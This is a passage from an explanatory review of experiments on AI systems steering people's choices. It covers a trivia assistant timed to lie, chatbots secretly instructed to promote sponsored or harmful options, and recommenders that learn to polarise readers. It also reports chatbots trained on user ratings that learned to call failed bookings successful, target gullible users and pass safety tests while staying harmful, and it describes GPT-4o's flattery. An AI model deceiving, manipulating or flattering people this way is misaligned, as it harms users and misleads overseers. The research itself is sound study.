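A machine can also steer people by choosing when to give bad advice. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) had 25 teams of three students play a trivia game with an AI assistant. In each of 25 rounds, the players answered a question, saw the AI's answer, talked it over and divided influence points among the team members and the AI. The team scored the points it had given to whoever answered correctly, so it needed to judge whom to trust.

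For the first ten rounds, the AI answered correctly 75 per cent of the time. After that, a controller decided each round whether the AI should tell the truth. When the AI lied, it gave the same answer as the most accurate player so far, if that player was wrong that round. For example, if the team had given 40 per cent of its points to the AI and 30 per cent to that player, their shared wrong answer would waste 70 per cent of the points.

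Every exposed lie costs the AI some trust, so the controller needs a human model to weigh the damage now against its influence later. One version used a model from psychology, in which the average level of trust is

trust = (1 + wₛnₛ) / (2 + wₛnₛ + w_f n_f)

Here nₛ and n_f count the AI's correct and incorrect answers so far, and wₛ and w_f set how strongly people react to each. If both weights are 1, an AI with eight right answers and two wrong ones has a trust level of 0.75, and two lies lower it to 0.64. The actual model also splits trust between teammates and allows different weights for people and the AI. The other version used a neural network trained on the players' behaviour, with a memory of the last five rounds.

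The 13 teams that faced the network-based controller scored significantly lower than in the opening rounds (p < 0.01). The 12 teams that faced the psychological version also scored lower, but not significantly (p = 0.12). With so few teams, this result is weak evidence either way. The difference between the two attacks was significant (p < 0.05).

Some of the harm may have come from the AI being less accurate, whatever the timing of its wrong answers. Musaffar and colleagues compare the attacks with the opening rounds. Comparing them with an AI that gave as many wrong answers at random times would show more clearly what the timing added. The gap between the two versions suggests that a better human model makes an attack more damaging, unless one version gave wrong answers more often.

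Teams grew suspicious of the AI and gave its answers fewer points as the attack went on, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this came too late to prevent the damage. They also gave the records of the games to four language models, which had to divide the points themselves. All four scored significantly worse under attack, so replacing the human players with these models would not have solved the problem.

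### From a hundred clicks to ordinary life

These experiments show that an imperfect model, learned from a modest amount of data, can shift the choices of people who don't know a controller is influencing them. They provide much less evidence of how far such a model could shift a purchase or a vote.

One reason is that the participants had little money at stake. In the two-square task they received 40 cents plus a cent per reward, and under RaCaS the people with the most evenly divided choices earned only about three cents more than the others, an amount for which few people would study a pattern closely. They also had no reason to prefer one square before they started, whereas a shopper has needs, habits and a budget. Moving someone from indifference to choosing one option 70 per cent of the time is probably much easier than overturning an existing preference.

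The task also helps the controller by showing people only the result of the square they picked. A shopper can often look up another seller's price, which makes the alternatives harder to hide. A news feed is closer to the experiment, because its users don't see what it left out.

RaCaS's large effect in a controlled task doesn't guarantee a large effect elsewhere, and Shani-Narkiss and colleagues accept that it may shrink in everyday settings. They cite evidence from outside the laboratory on "nudges", which are small changes in how choices are presented. Maier and colleagues (2022) found that the average effect of nudges falls to 0.04 standard deviations after a correction for unpublished studies, compared with 1.16 for RaCaS. The comparison is rough because many nudges treat everyone alike, while RaCaS adapts to each person. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also call their result a lower bound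 because they chose many of RaCaS's settings arbitrarily and could improve them, but that argument applies only to the same task.

Musaffar and colleagues expect their own attack to be largely ineffective in the real world, because it relies on learning quickly who was right, as players do in a trivia game. A hospital may not find out for months whether a treatment decision was correct, and sometimes never does. The delay would deprive the controller of data, but it would also make bad advice harder for staff to notice.

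Companies have far more data than these researchers had, and years to use it, but more data doesn't automatically produce a good simulated person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a large model trained on people's choices in many psychology experiments, on a task in which the better of two options changes from time to time. The choices Centaur generated did not match human behaviour. Training a controller in simulation requires whole sequences of realistic choices, so a model that predicts the next choice well may still be a poor substitute for a person.

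All these effects are also much weaker than the result of the convergence theorem of Snow and colleagues, in which a simulated person ends up taking the target action every time. The experiments don't contradict the theorem, because it assumes the controller has unlimited time and exact knowledge of the person. The two-square task allows 100 picks and a fixed budget of rewards. Without the budget, a controller could reward only the target, and most people would probably learn to choose it almost every time.

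The experiments give some measure of how much an inexact model of people weakens steering. The controller built by Dezfouli and colleagues did about six percentage points worse with real people than with simulated ones, and using the wrong human model removed most of the effect in simulation. People also differ in how steerable they are. Under RaCaS, the average preference for the target rose through most of the session, but individual results had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, and some people hardly moved from an even split.

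## How strongly do conversational AI advisers shift choices?

Li and Yin had to collect people's decisions and fit a neural network to them before they could alter an explanation. A chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce language, doesn't need this preparation. Its operator can instruct it to promote a product, and it will produce arguments and adjust them to the customer's replies. Researchers have tested such advisers on shoppers, people facing everyday dilemmas, the public in three countries and professional analysts.

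### From placement to persuasion

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Software marked a random fifth of the books shown to them as sponsored. Sponsored books therefore suited them no better than the rest on average, and someone choosing at random would pick one 20 per cent of the time.

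| What the shopper used | Chose a sponsored book | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that lists sponsored books first | 22.4% | 18.3–26.5% |
| Chatbot that shows sponsored books first but describes all books neutrally | 26.8% | 22.5–31.2% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade | 61.2% | 56.4–65.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 50.6–60.4% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 35.9–45.5% |

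Shoppers using the persuasive chatbot chose sponsored books at nearly three times the rate of those using a search page, the usual baseline for online shopping. The neutral chatbot is a better comparison for isolating the effect of persuasion, because it had the same interface as the persuasive one and differed only in its instructions. The rate did not differ significantly between the search page and the neutral chatbot, but the instruction to persuade raised it by 34 percentage points. If that instruction drove no one away from sponsored books, it changed the choice of about 47 per cent of the shoppers who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored one.

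Each person in the chat groups talked to one of five models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the models, but with about 80 people per model in each group, they could have detected only large ones.

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take one dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot created real conviction, since people who had merely given in would have taken the money. But most participants took the dollar even though books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. Many of them probably didn't care much which book they got, which would make them easy to persuade. The sponsored books also came from the top matches for the shopper's request, so shoppers who switched to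 one may have given up little.

### When the promoted option is worse

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) tested AI advisers that promoted options designed to be bad. Each of the 233 participants considered three hypothetical scenarios, either financial, such as buying a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as a fight with a close friend. Every scenario had one best option and three inferior ones. The inferior options included a nonexistent product and a subscription that locked the buyer in for the financial scenarios, and avoidance and self-blame for the emotional ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an adviser.

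One group had a neutral adviser that tried to help. A second group's adviser had a hidden objective to promote one of the inferior options. A third group's adviser had a hidden objective and a set of psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt. According to *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a Nonalgorithmic blog post by Azra Bihorac, an adviser with a hidden objective scored 100 points if the person ended up with the option it was promoting, 50 for another inferior option and 0 for the best one. The journal *PNAS* published a revised version of the study in September 2026.

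The preprint and the published version report the effect differently. The preprint counts how often people switched to a harmful option.

| Scenarios | Neutral adviser | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The preprint's abstract gives different rates for financial decisions, 35.8 per cent with the neutral adviser and 62.3 per cent with the adviser with a hidden objective. This makes the gap 26.5 percentage points instead of 33.1.

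The published version, as Nonalgorithmic reports it, finds that the hidden objective multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly 5 to 8. The proportion of people who preferred one rose by a smaller factor. In the preprint's emotional scenarios, the two rates, 42.3 and 12.8 per cent, differ by a factor of 3.3, while the corresponding odds, 0.73 and 0.15, differ by a factor of 5.0. The financial rates in the table give an odds ratio of 4.0.

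Converting rates to odds therefore explains much of the apparent jump, but the percentage-point gaps also changed, to as much as 38 in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. Both versions have 233 participants, so new data probably doesn't explain the change. More likely, the published analysis uses a slightly different measure, such as which option people preferred after the conversation instead of whether they switched. A smaller gap can still produce a high odds ratio if few people preferred an inferior option to begin with. For example, a rise from 5 to 25 per cent is only 20 points but multiplies the odds by more than 6.

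The neutral adviser also improved some people's choices, which widens the gap between the groups. In the financial scenarios, people who talked to it switched to the best option in 31.7 per cent of cases, compared with about 5 per cent for people who talked to the other two advisers. The gap therefore includes both the harm from a bad adviser and the benefit of a good one. A group with no adviser would have helped to separate the two effects.

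### Do manipulative tactics add anything?

Psychological tactics hardly changed the rates in Sabour and colleagues' experiment. But the study split 233 people into six groups, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

In a larger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They distinguish how often a model tries manipulative tactics ("propensity") from whether people change their beliefs or behaviour ("efficacy").

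Participants first gave a view on a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between a steady and a risky investment fund, or said which of two invented food supplements they preferred. They then discussed the question with the chatbot for at least five exchanges or, in the comparison group, turned over cards with written arguments. Both the chatbot and the cards pushed one side, which the researchers assigned at random. Both versions of the chatbot had a covert goal, but one was instructed not to deceive or invent misinformation, while the other was instructed to use specific manipulative tactics.

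Akbulut and colleagues report the effects as odds ratios, so the percentages below come from their counts. "Changed sides" includes only people who initially opposed the promoted option. The money came from participants' bonuses.

| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with a goal | Chatbot with a goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides, finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides, public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
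| Changed sides, health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Invested money, finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Donated money, public policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Paid for a trial, health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbot was most effective on financial questions. On health, the version without manipulative tactics did no better than the cards, and it was significantly worse at strengthening a preference people already had. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health topics may have made it less engaging, and participants rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health. The health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, were also unusually persuasive.

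The AI advisers influenced people's opinions more than their decisions to commit money. Only the financial task showed a significant effect on whether people committed any money, and in that task they were investing in the allocation they had just chosen. A small shift could also count as changing sides, such as a move from 45 to 55 on the 100-point opinion scale.

Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to look for eight manipulative tactics, including false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt, in the policy conversations. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of responses from the chatbot instructed to use them, and in 8.8 per cent from the chatbot given only a goal. The two versions still had much the same effect on policy views. In the other two areas, the instructions sometimes increased the effect, most clearly on health, where 55 per cent changed sides with the instructions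 and 41 per cent without them.

The counts of tactics are approximate. The model that produced them agreed with experts on 95 per cent of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57 per cent of a harder set that included borderline cases.

Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired. Conversations that used them were less likely to end in the intended change, while conversations that disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources of information were more likely to. These are correlations, so the cause could run the other way, since a person's resistance may prompt the model to try fear.

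Salvi and colleagues found similar hints in the bookshop. The persuasive chatbot praised sponsored books lavishly in almost every conversation, but praise didn't predict which conversations led to a sponsored choice. The best predictors were warnings and caveats about the other books, followed by short, flat descriptions of them. The chatbot rarely made outright false claims. It steered largely by selecting and framing information, as the assistant in the headphones example did when it left out a remark about aeroplane noise. But the researchers didn't control when the models used each technique, so the study can't show how much any one contributed.

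### Experts and an opinionated agent

Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether professional training protects people from this kind of influence. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 50 analysts worked with Claude Code, an agent that can write and run analysis code, to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand its advisory programme. The analysts had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what.

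The work involved four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. One was whether to measure productivity by yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. A coin toss decided which option the agent would favour for each choice. The agent had to argue for that option without distorting the data, and to give way if the evidence went against it. The analysts didn't know the agent had a preset preference.

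They chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time. An agent without influence would have matched them about half the time, because its leaning was random. If nobody reacted against the agent, it reversed about 72 per cent of the decisions that would otherwise have gone the other way. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the rate for each choice:

- 92 per cent for the measure of productivity
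- 90 per cent for how to weight the data
- 82 per cent for the method of comparison
- 81 per cent for which farms to include

Some analysts stated a preference before the agent made its case. They changed their minds 60 per cent of the time when the agent argued for the other option, compared with only 6 per cent when it agreed with them. The second figure roughly indicates how often analysts reconsider for their own reasons, so the agent probably caused most of the reversals.

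The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent favoured expansion, 54 per cent of analysts recommended it, compared with 36 per cent when it leaned the other way. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports statistical tests for the overall recommendation, which could also be to prolong the programme. The result was significant without adjustment (p = 0.037), but not in the main model, which adjusted for the analysts' characteristics (p = 0.069). Both tests were one-sided, and two-sided tests would roughly double these values. With 50 analysts, the study can't settle whether the agent changed the advice the cooperative received.

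The analysts had calculated the programme's effect before they made a recommendation, so they could compare it with a fixed threshold, a 3 to 4 per cent improvement in productivity. This left less room for argument. Obozrevatel points out that the agent could still have influenced the calculation through the earlier choices of method.

The researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's leanings to make their influence measurable, so 86 per cent isn't an estimate of how often analysts follow an ordinary coding agent. The analysts weren't making a mistake when they followed it, since both options were defensible and a good argument is a reason to change one's mind. The result is more worrying when many people use the same model to make decisions. If it leans the same way for all of them, their separate analyses could agree without independently supporting the conclusion.

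Another 11 analysts chose to work without an agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who had one, and six of them made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50. They were less experienced on average, so the study doesn't show that the agent caused either difference.

### Do people notice?

Only the bookshop experiment asked people directly whether something had steered them and then checked their answers. Of the people who used the persuasive chatbot, 22.3 per cent reported any bias, and they identified the books it had promoted with 80 per cent accuracy. Salvi and colleagues combine these two measures into a detection score, counting everyone who reported no bias as zero. The score was 17.9 per cent for the persuasive chatbot, 9.5 per cent for the one that also hid its intent, and 2.9 per cent for the search page, though the search page had little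 influence to detect.

Telling the chatbot to hide its persuasion made the persuasion harder to detect but also less effective. The chatbot praised and personalised less, and it described the unsponsored books more fairly. Even so, 40.7 per cent of shoppers chose a sponsored book, about twice the rate expected by chance.

Warnings and labels raised the detection score to 35.1 per cent. This probably understates awareness, because a shopper who saw a "Sponsored" label but didn't regard it as bias scored zero. More importantly, labels had little effect on choices. The rate fell by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so labels may help a little, but they clearly didn't remove most of the effect. This comparison is slightly weaker than the others because Salvi and colleagues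 ran the labelled version in February and the unlabelled one in January.

This is hard to reconcile with the theory of cheap talk, in which a shopper who knows that a seller always wants the same sale learns nothing from its recommendation. Perhaps the labelled shoppers found the details in the chatbot's descriptions useful whatever its motive, or simply didn't connect the label with how the chatbot argued. Salvi and colleagues favour the second explanation. After the choice, they told everyone the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, then offered the dollar again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in all the persuasion groups, including the one that had seen labels from the start, and by only 1.2 points in the search group.

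In Sabour and colleagues' study, most people found the harmful advisers helpful.

| Called the adviser helpful | Neutral | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial scenarios | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Emotional scenarios | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

People can call an adviser helpful and still have doubts about it. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about ulterior motives, but some participants brought them up anyway. In the financial scenarios, 13.2 per cent did so when the adviser had only a hidden objective and 28.9 per cent when it also had tactics, compared with none for the neutral adviser. Others may have been suspicious without saying so. The tactics seem to have raised suspicion without making the adviser more effective. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10 per cent of each group mentioned ulterior motives, and the differences between groups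 were not significant.

Akbulut and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot, which argued for one side, had given them "a balanced and objective perspective". On a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3, average agreement was between 3.5 and 3.7 for finance and policy, and about 2.5 for health, where the chatbot was also least effective. Without ratings of a neutral chatbot, it is hard to tell whether people saw any difference between one-sided and balanced advice.

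The analysts tended to adopt the agent's reasoning as their own. When they explained their decisions, 77 per cent used its arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, while 15 per cent said that the arguments came from the AI. Of those who answered the final questionnaire, 52 per cent considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced those who acknowledged its leading role. People rarely cite their software when they explain a choice, so analysts who didn't credit the agent may still have known where the arguments came from. Even so, a manager who reads such an explanation could mistake the agent's case for the analyst's independent judgement.

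### Stakes, time and repetition

The raw percentages aren't comparable across the experiments, because people are much more likely to match an adviser by chance when they have two options than when they have five. One rough way to compare the experiments is to estimate the share of people who were moved, among those who would otherwise have chosen differently. This assumes that nobody moved the opposite way. For the bookshop, the table uses the neutral chatbot as the comparison. Where there were several versions of an adviser, it uses the one without added tactics or concealment.

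| Experiment | Share moved | What was at stake | Time with the adviser | Aim disclosed beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | 47% | A book or $1 | One short session, about 11 minutes including surveys | Only to the labelled group |
| Sabour and colleagues | 46% financial, 34% emotional | Nothing, hypothetical choices | At least ten turns | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 42% finance, 21% policy, none for health | Opinions, then a small bonus | At least five exchanges | No |
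| Anthropic's analysts | 72% | A recommendation to a fictional client | Median of 65 minutes for the task | No |

The studies still used different comparison groups. Akbulut and colleagues compared the chatbot with cards that were also one-sided, so their figures leave out any influence the two shared. Sabour and colleagues compared a harmful adviser with a helpful one, which makes the difference larger.

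The agent influenced the analysts more than the chatbots influenced the other participants, perhaps because the analysts were choosing between two reasonable methods and often had no settled view. It also worked with them for much longer. Policy opinions shifted less, as one would expect of views people already held. But the studies differ in too many ways to show which of these features matters. None involved a large purchase or a decision with lasting consequences for the participant, so they don't show how far a chatbot could sway someone with more to lose.

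Effects also vary by country. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, results in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. An effect measured on American shoppers may therefore be a poor guide to the effect in other countries.

None of the four experiments tested an adviser that learned from a person's decisions in order to steer later ones. All the advisers could respond to what a person wrote, so each conversation had a kind of feedback loop. Sabour and colleagues' advisers also had participants' personality profiles and could tailor their arguments from the start, but the profiles were fixed, so using them didn't close the loop. A shop's closed-loop controller would record which arguments had led a customer to buy and use them again on the next visit. RaCaS came closer to this, using rewards over 100 choices.

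Among the conversational studies, the analysts' experiment came closest, because one agent accompanied each person through four related decisions. But the coin tosses determined the agent's leanings, so it couldn't base its next aim on the analyst's response to the last one.

In Sabour and colleagues' emotional scenarios, participants were somewhat more likely to switch to a harmful option in later scenarios than in earlier ones, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.06). The researchers suggest that people's initial reluctance to take an AI's advice on emotional matters may fade with repeated use. Salvi and colleagues consider it equally possible that repeated use would make shoppers more sceptical, and one shopping session isn't enough to tell which effect would be stronger.

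## Can a system learn to steer people without being told to?

RaCaS had a preset target square, and Salvi and colleagues instructed their chatbot to promote certain books. A system can also learn to steer people when its developers choose no target action and ask only for more clicks or better ratings. This can happen if a signal changes what a person will want later and the system's reward also counts that later behaviour.

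### When changing a person pays

Suppose a news site shows a reader one article in each of 30 rounds, on either topic A or topic B. She clicks on A with probability 0.6 and on B with probability 0.4. Once she has seen ten articles on B, though, the topic grows on her and she clicks on it with probability 0.9. The expected number of clicks is

always A: 30 × 0.6 = 18

always B: 10 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.9 = 4 + 18 = 22

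Showing B earns the site two fewer expected clicks than showing A over the first ten rounds but 0.3 more in every round after that, so B's total is ahead from round 17. A system that maximises clicks over 16 rounds would show A throughout, while one that maximises them over 30 would show B, although nobody told it to promote B. The gain depends on how much the reader's interest changes. If ten articles raised her interest in B only to 0.7, both policies would earn 18 expected clicks over 30 rounds.

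A system that optimizes only for the next click can also change her preferences by accident. Suppose it shows her whichever topic she currently prefers, but tries B in one round out of ten to keep its estimates up to date. After about 100 rounds, she will have seen about ten articles on B, enough to make her prefer it, and the system will detect the change and switch to B.

An incentive to steer is therefore different from the ability to steer, and from steering that has occurred. A system has the incentive if changing people would raise its score. It has the ability if some signals would change people and it can find them. Showing that steering has occurred requires evidence that the system changed people.

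### Incentives that training can uncover

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes that an algorithm causes in the data it later receives. On a news site, the algorithm can change readers' interests or cause some readers to leave. Either can make later clicks easier to predict. The shift can also be welcome, as when a collision alarm leads drivers to brake and prevents the crash it predicted.

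Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve the learner's score, and "revealed" if the learner would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training. An incentive can be present without being revealed. For example, a recommender that gets credit only for the next click cannot learn that showing a certain item now would bring more clicks later.

Krueger and colleagues used a small game to test how easily a program can start acting on such an incentive. Each round, the program either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and adds one point in the next. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points a round and one that always defects averages −0.5, but defecting always scores better in the current round. They wanted programs that optimized only the current round's score, and ordinary training produced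 them.

They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better, so the method copied them, and large populations often ended up cooperating. The rewards were unchanged, and each learner still trained only on the current round. Cooperation spread even when the method replaced learners after every round, probably because a learner that cooperates now usually cooperated in the previous round and is collecting the benefit. Q-learning without selection between learners also failed the test in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

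Krueger and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a simulated news recommender. Its readers became more interested in whatever topic the site put at the top, and visited more or less often depending on how much they liked it. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders more than 60 per cent accurate. Rotating the learners between copies of the environment largely removed the problem in the game but not in the recommender.

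Krueger and colleagues programmed the shift into their simulated readers, so the experiment is not evidence that real readers would change. It does show that a developer can increase the shift by changing only the training method.

### Polarising readers in order to please them

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses a causal diagram to explain the incentive to steer users. In the path developers intend, a recommendation leads to a click, which produces a reward. In another path, the recommendation changes the reader's interests, which leads to later clicks and rewards. A system that learns from rewards over time can increase its rewards through both paths.

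Removing the second path is hard because the system can't observe users' interests directly. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the photos. The system has identical records for the two, although Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

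Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if a system can influence people's interests and would earn more by doing so. A system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have led it to recommend in a world where recommendations didn't affect people's interests. In that world, the 30-round news site would show A, so a system that has learned to show B exploits tampering.

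Researchers used a simulation to test whether a standard algorithm would learn to steer people without being told to. A Q-learning program made 30 recommendations to each simulated reader, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earned a reward for each click. A "strong left" reader began with a 0.4 probability of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 probability of clicking on a centrist or a right-wing one. Articles from the opposing side made partisan readers more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a probability of 0.75.

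The program learned a strategy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried left-wing and centrist articles to find out the reader's political leaning. It then showed left-wing readers mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which hardened their views. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they clicked on. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. It gave centrists what they already liked, because it had no way to polarise them. It used the same strategy on simulated readers with profiles it had not met in training.

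A much cruder policy earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first ten rounds and then sticking with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training kept producing the polarising strategy even though a nearly harmless one was about as good. But the polarising strategy's advantage was narrow, and it might have disappeared if a few readers had left the site in annoyance during the second phase.

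### Whose preferences should count?

In the news example, 22 clicks look better than 18, but the reader who supplies most of those clicks is not quite the reader who arrived. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, build a general model of this problem. Each person has a cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions and determines how the person rates what the system does. The system's actions can change θ. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement then has, in simplified notation, the objective

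U = sum over t of R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ)

Here sₜ is the situation at time t, aₜ is the system's action, and R is the rating that a person in state θₜ gives that action. Because the person rates each action by their tastes at that moment, the system gets credit for satisfying tastes that it created.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. His total rating is zero after two rounds and positive from the third round on, so in any session longer than two rounds, the best policy for maximizing the total is to convert him.

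Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person with two possible sets of preferences, where the system can cause a predictable and permanent switch from one to the other. If the system's best long-run average reward is higher after the switch than without it, then every optimal policy causes the switch once the time horizon is long enough. This is because the system loses reward only once to cause the switch, while the extra reward it earns afterward keeps growing. The news example meets the condition, since 0.9 is more than 0.6, and a horizon of 17 rounds is long enough.

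Shortening a system's planning horizon doesn't reliably remove its incentive to steer people. Clickbait gets a click now but loses some of the reader's trust in the site, so a system optimized only for the next click will recommend it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

They also compare eight objectives that a developer might choose and find a flaw in each.

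| Whose ratings count | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards the system for making people easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Disregards earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even in a single round |
| The person at the start | Can keep people from changing their minds |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
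| The person at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they change | Often leaves nothing for the system to do |
| The person now, with no regard for later | Still permits clickbait |
| One version of the person that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose that version |
| Every version the person could become, each of which must be no worse off than without the system | Often leaves nothing for the system to do |

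A system whose objective is fixed to a person's original preferences can even push the person to abandon them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition would urge him into poetry and keep him there, unhappy.

These toy examples prove only that each objective can fail. The mathematics also can't determine which influence is acceptable. Bob's numbers could equally describe a child who hates piano practice and comes to love it, so that judgement has to come from outside the model.

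### Chatbots that learn from a thumbs-up

Whether a language model would find such strategies in practice depends on its training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already been through safety training. The researchers trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. Each round of training made well-rated kinds of reply more likely, and the updated chatbot then talked to the simulated users again. Nobody told the chatbot to manipulate anyone, but the researchers designed the users so that harmful replies would often earn better ratings.

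Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in four settings:

- Users who felt drawn to drugs, violence or theft gave better ratings to encouragement, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.
- Users who wanted to book a ticket disliked hearing about errors, and they couldn't see whether a booking had gone through. The chatbot learned to report failed bookings as successful.
- Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, rated the chatbot higher later on if they tried it and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more of them went ahead.
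- Users with political opinions liked agreement, and the chatbot learned to agree with even the most extreme views.

Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues also tested a population in which only 2 per cent of users did. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from background information about them, and it behaved harmfully only towards them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could still identify them when the background information didn't describe them as gullible. A random sample of 50 conversations from such a system would include one with a susceptible user on average, but 36 per cent of such samples would include none.

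Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot scored the same as before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the test scores, making the chatbot look safer than it was. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but no version worked well everywhere. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk customers out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

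Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also became more harmful under the same training. But the susceptible users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues describe those who enjoyed the harmful activity as unrealistic. The closest evidence they cite from real people is a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions.

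The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. When Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and the harm didn't increase significantly. Their chatbots learned to win approval from users as they already were, or to sway a single decision, but didn't learn, as the news site did, to change a person over ten rounds and then benefit from the change.

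A model that tries to manipulate people doesn't necessarily succeed, a point *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) takes from the study by Akbulut and colleagues. Researchers can use a simulated user built to reward flattery to test whether a model tries to manipulate, but not to measure the effect on people.

### What happened with real users

A commercial chatbot soon provided a partial test. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become absurdly flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company initially thought that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened its primary reward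 signal, and reports that the company withdrew the update.

OpenAI's checks before the launch had not prevented the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but that the company went ahead because real users rated it well in a trial. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

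The episode supports Williams and colleagues' simpler finding that training on user approval can produce flattery. It gives no sign of the targeting, since ordinary users noticed the flattery and complained, and it doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. By the reasoning of Carroll and colleagues, this change should help if users tire of flattery, but it also gives a system more time in which it could benefit from changing people.

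Optimising for approval doesn't have to lead a system to influence people. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes chatbots trained to earn "love" reactions. Users tended to give these at the end of a conversation, so the chatbots learned to say "bye" more often and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. The most heavily optimised version sometimes said goodbye on every turn, which raised its predicted score without changing what users wanted. If a simple shortcut like this is available, training may well produce it before it produces a system that changes people.

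### Do deployed recommenders change what people want?

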